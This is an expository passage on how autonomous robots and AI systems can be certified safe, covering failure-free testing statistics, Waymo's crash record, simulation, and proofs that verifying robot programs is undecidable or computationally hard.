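The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million with $\theta$ at 90%, and rises to 476 million with $\theta$ at 10%. An even prior, with $\theta$ at 50%, gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. At 95% the formula gives zero, because the certifier already has the required confidence. The method lets a certifier make rigorous use of earlier evidence, but the safety claim then depends largely on how well the prior is justified.

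A good prior can also increase the mileage needed if a death occurs. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a certifier with the 90% prior needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of Zhao's co-authors defended priors by arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, but accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove.

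### What breaks the formula

These calculations all assume independent trials, a fixed failure rate and test conditions that match those of use, but none of these assumptions holds for fleets of robots.

Adding up hours from different copies is misleading when a shared design fault has a shared trigger, as in the Boeing 787's generator units. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots works around the clock from March to the following January without a failure. That is about 80 million robot-hours, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 27 million hours. If the program mishandles leap years, all 10,000 robots may still fail together on the next 29 February. None of the recorded hours fell on that date, so they included no relevant trials for this fault.

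Trials on a single robot can be related too. A car that waits at a junction and classifies the same pedestrian 100 times has not passed 100 independent trials, and a tester who counts 100 will calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that is up to 100 times too low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with this by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that the software fails again immediately after a failure.

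The records may also lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned action. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and some logs record only that it was wrong, not which error it made. The paper shows that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

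Strictly, the count must start again after a software update, since the new version is a different robot. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's record a certifier can carry over, using the same 90% prior and a record of 69 million miles without a death. If the certifier is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the certifier is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, which is over a quarter of the original mileage, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million more.

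A change of surroundings has a similar effect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer months. Further driving in the colder months adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether those months are harder for this particular car.

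Random trials are most misleading when someone can choose the robot's inputs deliberately. A robot that fails only on one specific combination of 20 readings would almost certainly pass 3 million random trials, and its failure rate under random inputs would be tiny. But that rate doesn't describe the risk from a person who knows the combination and sends it.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

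When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's test fleet was the largest, with 55 cars and 1.3 million miles driven in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that succeeded Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. That is enough to test some of the claims in the table above.

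Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human injury figures because people are thought not to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It counts every crash in which its car was struck or struck something, whoever was at fault, except those involving cars in parking spaces.

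On this comparison, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo had about 180 of these crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. A difference this large is not due to chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74%. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and from 48% for front-to-rear collisions to 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

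Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks are valuable. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right because they cover different periods and count different kinds of crash, and a local result can depend heavily on those choices.

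The mileage supports a narrower claim than "this robot is safe." Waymo pools all its software releases because dividing the data by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. The 82% is therefore an average over past versions, and the company relies on separate evaluations to approve each new one. The benchmark is the average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, so the record reflects the cars and that support together. Quartz (2026) notes that the vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. None of this undermines the comparison within those conditions, but it limits how far anyone can extend it.

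Rarer outcomes are harder to judge. Waymo had about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the benchmark of about 58. An estimate based on three events is imprecise, and the underlying average could plausibly be as high as nine, though that would still be far below 58.

Waymo reports no result for deaths alone because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles shows why, although it covers all roads and is only a rough guide for city streets. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the rule of three requires. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

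Waymo's fleet now accumulates miles fast enough for these numbers to be practical. An earlier company update reported more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which the fleet would reach 578 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026. If its true death rate is 80% below the human one, there is about an 87% chance that it will have had two deaths or fewer by then, few enough to prove an improvement. If the true improvement is only 20%, Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years at the same pace. Driving on public roads can thus show a large reduction in deaths fairly soon, but a certifier who must decide before the cars drive among the public cannot use that evidence.

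### Making trials faster

Some machines are easier to test because they act rarely. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it. A test rig can feed it inputs one after another, so minutes of testing cover years of service. For a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in ten hours, this cuts the expected time to the first failure from over a million years to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might be suitable for this kind of testing, but a flight controller is not, because it processes ten or more inputs a second in normal use. The same is true of a robot that continuously senses its surroundings as it moves.

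Simulation can speed up the testing of busy machines in the same way. If a simulation ran 2,000 times faster than the robot, as in the network software experiment by Pellen and colleagues, 10,000 copies could complete 3 billion hours in about six days. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with 20 million driven on the road. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to running very large numbers of trials.

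Testers can reduce the number of trials even further with importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot fails only when there is glare on its camera and a person is crouching in the aisle, and even then only one time in ten. If each condition independently occurs once in 1,000 entries, the robot fails once in 10 million entries. A tester would need about a billion ordinary simulated entries to see 100 failures. If the tester instead makes each condition occur half the time, independently, the robot fails once in 40 entries, so 4,000 entries are enough. Each failure then counts as only 4 millionths of a failure, because the test made that combination of conditions 250,000 times too common. With this correction, the estimate comes out the same from 250,000 times fewer entries.

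This works only for dangers the tester has thought of. Of the 4,000 entries, about 1,000 had neither glare nor a crouching person. If the robot passed them all, the rule of three bounds its failure rate in ordinary conditions at 0.3%, 30,000 times the rate the tester just estimated. To show that unforeseen failures are no more frequent than that estimate, the tester would still need tens of millions of ordinary trials.

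Another approach is to replay known accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many deadly human mistakes. Replays cannot reveal deadly mistakes that only the software would make, because human crash records don't contain them.

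### How far to trust a simulated trial

However many simulated trials a robot passes, it may fail in reality where the simulation shows a success. The real failure rate is therefore at most the sum of two parts:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure but simulated success}).$$

Simulation can reduce the first part almost to zero. The second part requires paired trials, in which the tester runs the same situation in the simulation and on a physical robot. If 50 paired trials show no hidden failure, the probability of one could still be as high as 5.8%. A billion more simulated trials would not lower that figure, because it depends only on the number of paired trials.

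This matters especially for learned robot policies, programs that have learned from data how to choose a robot's actions, for example when picking up and stacking objects. Laboratories often run only tens of physical trials per task, because a person usually has to put the objects back after each one. Failure-free records of various lengths can support at most the following claims.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
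|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Most policies fail some trials. One that succeeds in 18 out of 20 has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If another policy succeeds in 14 out of 20, that is only weak evidence that it is worse, because two equally good policies would differ by that much or more about a quarter of the time.

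A simulator can be useful without being accurate. If it shows half the real failure rate for every policy, it will still rank the policies correctly, and simulated and real success rates will correlate perfectly. That is enough for a developer choosing between policies, but a certifier needs the failure rate itself, which the simulator would understate by half. To show that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than one trial in 1,000, the certifier would need about 3,000 trials run both in simulation and on the robot, with no missed failures. But 3,000 failure-free trials on the robot would support the same limit on its failure rate without a simulator.

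## Why no program can judge every robot program

A certifier who reads the warehouse robot's table can find a combination lock that tests would almost certainly miss. But no program can do this kind of checking for every robot with unlimited memory, because of a limit on computers that Alan Turing proved in 1936. It would have to determine correctly, from any such robot's code and a requirement, whether the robot could ever break that requirement.

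### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program that has been running for a year may still stop tomorrow.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives the usual proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program stops or runs for ever. If such a program A existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own text as input. If A answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If A answers "runs for ever", D stops. A must then be wrong about what D does when given its own text, because D stops if A answers "runs for ever"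 and runs for ever if A answers "stops". So A cannot exist, and any program offered in its place will, for some inputs, answer wrongly or never answer.

A program can be hard to judge even if it is short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists, so the program stops exactly when the conjecture is false. A general solution to the halting problem would determine whether any given program stops, and would therefore settle the conjecture.

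### Rice's theorem, and why robots need their own

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result from stopping to almost everything else programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. One such property is whether a program ever prints the word *fire*. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

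The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. To find out whether a computation stops, we can write a program that runs it without printing anything, then prints *fire* once it finishes. This program has the property exactly when the computation stops, so a verifier that could judge every program correctly would solve the halting problem.

This construction does not work for a robot, because the robot would ignore its sensors and take no action while it waited for the unknown computation to finish. As Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out, Rice's theorem therefore does not apply directly to robots, which never stop and must respond in every cycle.

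Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem directly to agents. Jilk describes an agent as a policy, a program that computes the next action from the history of everything the agent has sensed and done. A set of rules sorts histories into Good and Bad. Jilk assumes that at least one history is Bad, that the empty history is Good, and that after any Good history some action will keep it Good, whatever the agent senses next. Under these assumptions, at least one policy always follows the rules and at least one does not. Jilk concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can tell the two kinds of policy apart in every case.

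This argument has a gap. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that get stuck on some history and never produce an action. The programs that get stuck may be the only hard cases, and a robot that always responds on time is not one of them. A proof that the difficulty remains for such robots needs hard cases that never get stuck.

### A robot with a second job

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen do this by spreading the unknown computation over the robot's working life. Here is their proof applied to the warehouse robot, which now has unlimited memory.

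1. Take any program $e$ and ask whether it stops when its input is its own text. No program can answer this correctly for every $e$.
2. Build a robot that takes the action "wait" in every cycle, whatever its sensors show. In each cycle it also carries out a few steps of $e$ and stores the intermediate results, so it still responds on time.
3. Add a switch. If $e$ ever stops, the robot changes to a second program that drives into occupied aisles.
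4. If $e$ runs for ever, the robot waits for ever and meets its specification. If $e$ stops, the robot has a possible run in which it enters an occupied aisle, so it lacks the property.
5. A short program can carry out steps 2 and 3 for any $e$. A verifier that judged every robot correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can be such a verifier.

Write $K$ for the set of programs that stop on their own text, $M(e)$ for the robot built from $e$, and $R_P$ for the set of robots that have the property. Then

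$$M(e) \in R_P \iff e \notin K.$$

The robot is good exactly when the computation $e$ never ends. If $e$ searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the robot is good exactly when the conjecture is true. A certifier could read and understand every line of the robot's program and still not know whether the robot is good.

A robot that only waits is useless, but a robot that fetches goods safely could just as well carry out $e$ in the background. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use idle robots because any robot can sit still and calculate, whereas combining two working robots may make no sense, for example if they have different bodies.

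An idle robot violates some requirements, such as answering every emergency call. For these requirements, the construction is reversed. The robot answers its calls while running $e$ in the background, and goes idle permanently if $e$ stops. Again, the robot is good exactly when $e$ never stops. An idle robot either meets a given requirement or breaks it, so one of the two constructions always applies.

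### What the proof assumes

The requirement must be non-trivial, because the construction needs one robot that meets it and one that does not. It must also be what Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regular, which means that it satisfies two conditions. If a run is unacceptable, adding a period of idling before it must not make it acceptable. If a run that consists only of idling is unacceptable, adding activity before it must not make it acceptable either.

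The aisle rule and the emergency-call rule are both regular, but a rule that expires, such as "never enter an occupied aisle in the first ten cycles", is not. A robot could idle for ten cycles, then drive into people, and still satisfy this rule. The rule is non-trivial, yet a program can decide whether any robot of this kind satisfies it by simulating all ten billion possible sequences of ten readings. The theorem would therefore be false without some condition like regularity. It applies to requirements that a robot can break at any point in an unlimited future.

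The robot also needs memory for the intermediate results of $e$, which may grow without limit. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robots either have processors with unlimited memory or can pass the computation to an outside computer, which reports back if the computation stops. Finally, the class of robots under examination must include the combinations with idle robots. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen contend that all familiar classes of autonomous robots do.

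Under these assumptions, the proof shows not only undecidability but also that no program can produce a list that eventually includes every good robot and never includes a bad one. For the aisle rule, a program can produce the corresponding list of bad robots by trying longer and longer sequences of readings on more and more robots, and adding each robot that enters an occupied aisle.

### Fast answers do not help

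Englert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a railway example. An engineer with a criminal past installs an automatic control for a set of points and hands over its source code. A robot guard must hold her until it finds out whether the control could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The guard should release her if the code is harmless and keep her in custody otherwise. It has all the information it needs, and one of the two choices is clearly right, but no program can make the right choice for every possible control. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do so.

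In a harder version of the story, the engineer also promises that the control always finishes quickly, within $c \cdot n + c$ steps for an input of $n$ signals and some fixed $c$. The halting problem still applies, even though this promise rules out endless loops. If nobody knows whether some program B stops on an input $y$, the control can store both and, when it receives $n$ signals, simulate the first $n$ steps of B on $y$. If B stops within those steps, the control sends the train towards the workers. Every response is quick, and anyone can check a single input in moments. But a dangerous input exists exactly when B eventually stops on $y$, and a checker that tries longer and longer inputs has no maximum length at which it could finish.

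The same method fixes the gap in Jilk's argument when an agent can break the rules at any time. A policy can simulate a computation for as many steps as its history has entries, and choose a bad action only if the computation has stopped by then. The policy always produces an action because each simulation has a limited number of steps.

In their earlier report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call the railway problem "somewhat special" because it requires one machine to judge another's program. A certifier must also judge a machine's program, so the problem is typical of certification.

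### From robots to AI systems in general

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend these arguments to AI systems of any kind, each with its own assumptions.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, treat an AI model as an arbitrary computer program with unlimited memory. They assume that someone has written a judge, a program that marks any output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. The judge must reject at least one input-output pair and accept at least one output for every input. No verifier can then decide, for every model, whether the judge would accept everything the model produces. To show why, they describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

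Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that can carry out any computation and can rewrite their own programs without limit. No program can decide, for every such system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next revision. The paper includes both abilities in its definition of general intelligence, so the result applies to an actual system only if it has them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certifier may still be able to verify one fixed system at one moment.

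Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. The programming language can express any computation, nothing limits running time or memory, the rules concern only visible behaviour, and the gatekeeper must base every verdict on finite evidence that a machine can check. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation but cannot confirm that every safe program is safe. For a requirement such as "answer every request eventually", it cannot always confirm either violations or compliance, because a delayed answer may still come and a program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next.

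The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses such results to argue against general guarantees for AI, and notes that the results concern the worst case. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related argument about any "sufficiently expressive" AI system. All these results hold for any class of programs broad enough to include the contrived ones in the proofs, whether or not the programs are intelligent.

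### A verifier that may answer "don't know"

A verifier can easily be sound if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, one that approves only robots whose programs contain no "enter" instruction is sound and runs in seconds. Englert and colleagues suggest a more useful version, in which manufacturers seeking approval for an autonomous machine would be required to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, even if no program could have found the proof.

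But a sound verifier cannot be complete, however long it runs. Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given sound verifier will never approve. The program searches for evidence that the verifier would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the verifier would approve a program that opens the safe, so it would not be sound. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program never opens the safe and the verifier never approves it. Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs. For four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the program built this way was only about 940 characters longer than the verifier.

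People may be able to see that the missed program is good. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes a program that runs a verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier reports that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A verifier that is never wrong cannot report that the program always stops, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the verifier can follow this proof in a minute, but the verifier itself has to output "don't know".

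Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that must never enter a harmful state, as long as the verifier always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. Adding the missed program to a list of approved ones doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write a new program that the extended verifier misses.

This limit may matter little in practice. No manufacturer needs to sell a robot that consults its own certifier and then misbehaves, so a certifier can reject such robots without excluding anything useful. The drawback of soundness depends on how many useful robots the certifier would reject, and the theorems don't determine that number.

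Pérez-Acle's simulations offer some evidence that hard cases are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. Sound methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions as safe. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe, and all of these performed the forbidden action within 128 steps. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour the methods could not settle. Short random programs are also a poor model of robot software, which is far longer and contains loops meant to run for years.

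### Fox's objection to Rice's theorem

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem does not settle whether a program can recognise moral or safely contained machines. The theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's outputs alone. Fox imagines a driverless bus carrying schoolchildren towards a cliff, with less than a second to choose a course. A program that takes an hour to find the right course has the same output as one that finds it in time, but it is not a moral driver. A programmer can always slow a program down with pointless loops without changing its output, so any requirement that limits computing time depends on more than outputs, and Rice's theorem does not cover it.

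Fox therefore rejects a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that used Rice's theorem to conclude that containment is undecidable. Fox does not claim to have shown that a program can decide containment, so the question remains open. Fox also gives an example of a requirement that Rice's theorem does not cover but that is still undecidable.

The objection is correct, but it does not affect the theorem about robots, because a run already records how many cycles the robot takes to act. "Signal a stop within ten cycles of seeing a person" is therefore a requirement on runs like any other, and it is regular. The robots in the proof and the programs in the railway example also respond on time in every cycle, so limiting the time for each response does not remove the difficulty.

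Fox's point matters more for requirements about a robot's inner workings. For example, a household robot might be required never to hold an unencrypted recording in memory. Two robots with identical runs can differ on this, so the theorem about runs does not apply. But the same construction still works if the robot stores such a recording when $e$ stops.

### Refusing some designs

The proof works only if the class of robots includes those built from $e$, and a certifier can refuse to consider them. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a small set of components proven to behave acceptably and combining them only in ways that preserve that behavior. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way without needing a general verifier to approve them. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that designers should make robots correct by construction.

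Melo and colleagues recommend that AI models should always halt, since this would make their other properties decidable. The railway example shows that halting on every input is not enough if inputs can be of any length. In the case that Melo and colleagues work out, the input also has a fixed length of $L$ bits, so a verifier can in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. They recognise that putting such a model inside a loop can make its behaviour undecidable again. A robot runs in such a loop, repeatedly sensing, computing and acting, and carrying its memory forward each time. One of their remedies is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes the robot's behaviour decidable, but limits how long the robot can work before someone restarts it.

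The certifier must also be able to recognise the permitted designs from their program text. Permitting only "programs that never enter an occupied aisle" would make every approved robot safe, but applying that rule means solving the original problem. A certifier can enforce a restriction such as "no loops inside a cycle and at most 1,000 bits of memory" by reading the program. Such a restriction will always exclude some good robots, and their makers will have to redesign them or do without a certificate.

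### Real robots have limited memory

Every robot built so far has limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to it. A memory of $m$ bits has at most $2^m$ possible states, and a program that follows every transition between them will eventually have checked them all.

If the robot that tests Goldbach's conjecture has a 64-bit counter, it can only reach numbers up to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so checking a finite set of numbers would show whether it will ever drive into an occupied aisle. Pérez-Acle cites a search that found no exception to the conjecture below $4 \times 10^{18}$. A certifier could settle whether the robot will do so by searching about four and a half times as far, without proving the conjecture.

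Gumbau Mezquita objects that limited memory makes the problem decidable only for one machine at a time. A manufacturer might want a single certificate for a program that will run on a series of robots, each with more memory than the last. It is again undecidable whether the program is safe at every finite memory size, because the program could run $e$ for as long as memory lasts and misbehave if $e$ stops. Such a program is safe at every size exactly when $e$ never stops.

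A certifier can avoid this limit by certifying only the models on sale and recertifying when their memory grows. A program can then, in principle, find the right answer for each model, though the model may have far too many states to examine.

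## The cost of inspecting a robot with limited memory

The time needed to reach the right answer about a robot with limited memory depends largely on how the manufacturer presents its design. The manufacturer can hand over a table of all the robot's states or the program that generates them, and the program may be far shorter than the table.

### Checking a table

A certifier who has the table can check it quickly. For the warehouse robot, the certifier begins with the starting state and reads its 10 entries. If any entry gives the action "enter" for a reading that indicates a person, the robot lacks the property. Otherwise, the certifier notes the next states listed in those entries, reads the entries for those states, and continues until no new states turn up. The robot has 21 states, so this takes at most 210 look-ups. This procedure is enough to expose the combination lock. For a table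 with $n$ states and $m$ readings, the check takes at most $n \cdot m$ look-ups, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the table.

This check assumes that any reading may follow any other. A manufacturer may object that some sequences never happen, for example because a locked door keeps people out of certain aisles. To account for this, the certifier has to add a model of the warehouse and search through combinations of robot and warehouse states. If there are 20 doors, each open or locked, the combined table has $21 \times 2^{20}$ states, or about 22 million, which a computer can still search in seconds.

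### What 300 bits do to the table

Most manufacturers supply a program instead of a table. A program that uses $b$ bits of memory can be in up to $2^b$ states, a problem engineers call state explosion. The following times are for a computer that examines a billion states a second.

| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
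| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

A robot that remembers whether each of 300 shelves is full or empty uses 300 bits of memory, which is less than 38 bytes. Those bits have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible states. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could store a table of all the states even with one state on every atom. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so a computer a million times faster would handle only about 20 more bits in the same time.

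The problem appears even in simple robot tasks. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) describes a robot that has to reach a particular room on a particular floor of a building. Any realistic model of this task had too many states for the tools then available to generate controllers automatically. The paper proposes exploiting the building's local structure to address this.

A certifier can search the table without storing all of it, using a method Walter Savitch found in 1970. To find out whether a robot can get from state A to state B within a given number of cycles, the method tries every possible halfway state C. For each one, it checks whether the robot can get from A to C and from C to B, each in half the number of cycles, by applying the same procedure again. With 300 bits there are about 300 levels of halving, and each level needs to store only a few states, so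 a few tens of kilobytes are enough. The method takes even longer than examining the whole table, but it uses little enough memory to place the problem in PSPACE.

The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because a robot like the one in the undecidability proof can run any computation that fits in its memory and enter an occupied aisle if the result is "yes". A fast method for judging every robot program would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Checking whether a program with $b$ bits can reach a bad state is thus PSPACE-complete. The same is true of other systems with short descriptions and many states. *Controllability of reaction systems* (2020) cites this result for reaction systems, a model inspired by the chemistry of living cells.

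Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier of finite systems has to give up soundness, completeness or speed. This holds if the verifier must take any finite system as input and if PSPACE is larger than P, as most experts believe.

### Robots that use their surroundings as memory

A robot with a small table can still be hard to inspect if it can change its surroundings. In *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*, Wareham and Vardy (2022) consider robots that move around a grid, sense nearby squares and alter them, for example by placing building materials or signs. The certifier knows the robot's table, its starting position and the whole map, and must determine whether the robot, which never makes an error, will build a given structure.

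Wareham and Vardy prove that, on standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can determine in every case whether a robot will build a given structure. In their proof, a single robot that senses only the square it is standing on works as a computer. The squares are its memory, which it reads and rewrites as it moves along them. Predicting whether the robot will build the structure therefore requires the certifier to predict the result of an arbitrary computation that fits on the grid, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A warehouse robot that shifts boxes could in principle use their positions as memory in the same way.

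Even robots that cannot alter anything and have only one internal state can be hard to judge as a team. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) describes identical robots whose positions on a grid work like the digits of a binary counter. As they move, they run through every combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula. One robot checks every combination and moves to a certain square if the formula comes out true. A certifier who could always predict whether that robot will move to that square could also determine whether any given formula can be made true, which is an NP-hard problem.

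Wareham warns against inferring difficulty from the number of combinations alone. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a set of towns by cable, but a fast method finds the cheapest one. A proof of hardness has to show that no such method works in every case.

In these grid worlds, the starting position determines everything that happens, so a certifier could check the robots by simulating them. But the robots may take exponentially many steps to finish, so Wareham also studies tasks with a deadline of $10(|E| + |Q|)^3$ steps, where $|E|$ is the number of squares and $|Q|$ the number of states per robot. With 10,000 squares and 21 states, the deadline is about $10^{13}$ steps, which a computer simulating a billion steps a second would reach in under three hours.

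Small changes to a problem can decide whether it is tractable. When there is a deadline, choosing a team from a library of ready-made controllers takes polynomial time if all the robots must have the same controller, but is intractable if the team may use two different ones. Wareham describes such results as interim guidelines because the model leaves out the errors and uncertainty of real robots.

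### One cycle can be hard enough

Inspection can be difficult even for a single robot with no memory. Suppose its sensors deliver $n$ bits in each cycle, and its program computes an action from them. The certifier wants to know whether any reading that indicates a person leads to the action "enter". With 300 sensor bits, there are again $2^{300}$ possible readings.

Anyone who has a dangerous reading can prove that it is dangerous by running the program on it once, so the search for one is an NP problem. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, we can start from satisfiability, the first problem that anyone proved NP-complete. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a whole formula true, as in

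$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3 \text{ or } x_4).$$

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause is true. For any such formula, we can write a robot program that works as follows:

1. The robot has one sensor bit for each variable, and a separate sensor that reports a person in the aisle.
2. In each cycle, the program evaluates the formula on the sensor bits.
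3. If the formula is true, the robot enters the aisle. If it is false, the robot waits.

The program is about as long as the formula and runs quickly. A dangerous reading exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A fast method for finding dangerous readings in any controller would therefore quickly solve satisfiability and every other problem in NP.

To approve the robot, a certifier must show that no dangerous reading exists, which is a coNP-complete problem. No known kind of evidence for this is always short, and most experts believe no such kind exists.

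### Turning a formula into a neural network

Many robots use a neural network to recognise objects or choose actions. The network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The most common kind, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a requirement is NP-complete.

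The proof again starts from a logical formula. Each variable $x_i$ becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and "not $x_i$" becomes $1 - x_i$. Suppose that the three terms of clause $j$ have the values $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$. One way to build the network is to give it these two outputs:

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \max(0,\; 1 - a_j - b_j - c_j)$$

$$y_2 = \sum_i \big[\max(0,\, x_i) - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1)\big]$$

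If every input is 0 or 1, each false clause subtracts 1 from $y_1$, so $y_1$ equals 1 only when all the clauses are true. Requiring $y_2 \le 0$ excludes inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, because each term of $y_2$ is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

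The proof also suggests how to check a network. Each unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which fast methods can solve. Checking the whole network is hard because $k$ units have up to $2^k$ on-off patterns.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu, a much-studied test case, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and so up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, as many as the states of 300 bits of memory. But tools can now check these networks quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed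 only about two seconds for many of them. When researchers first attempted these tasks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

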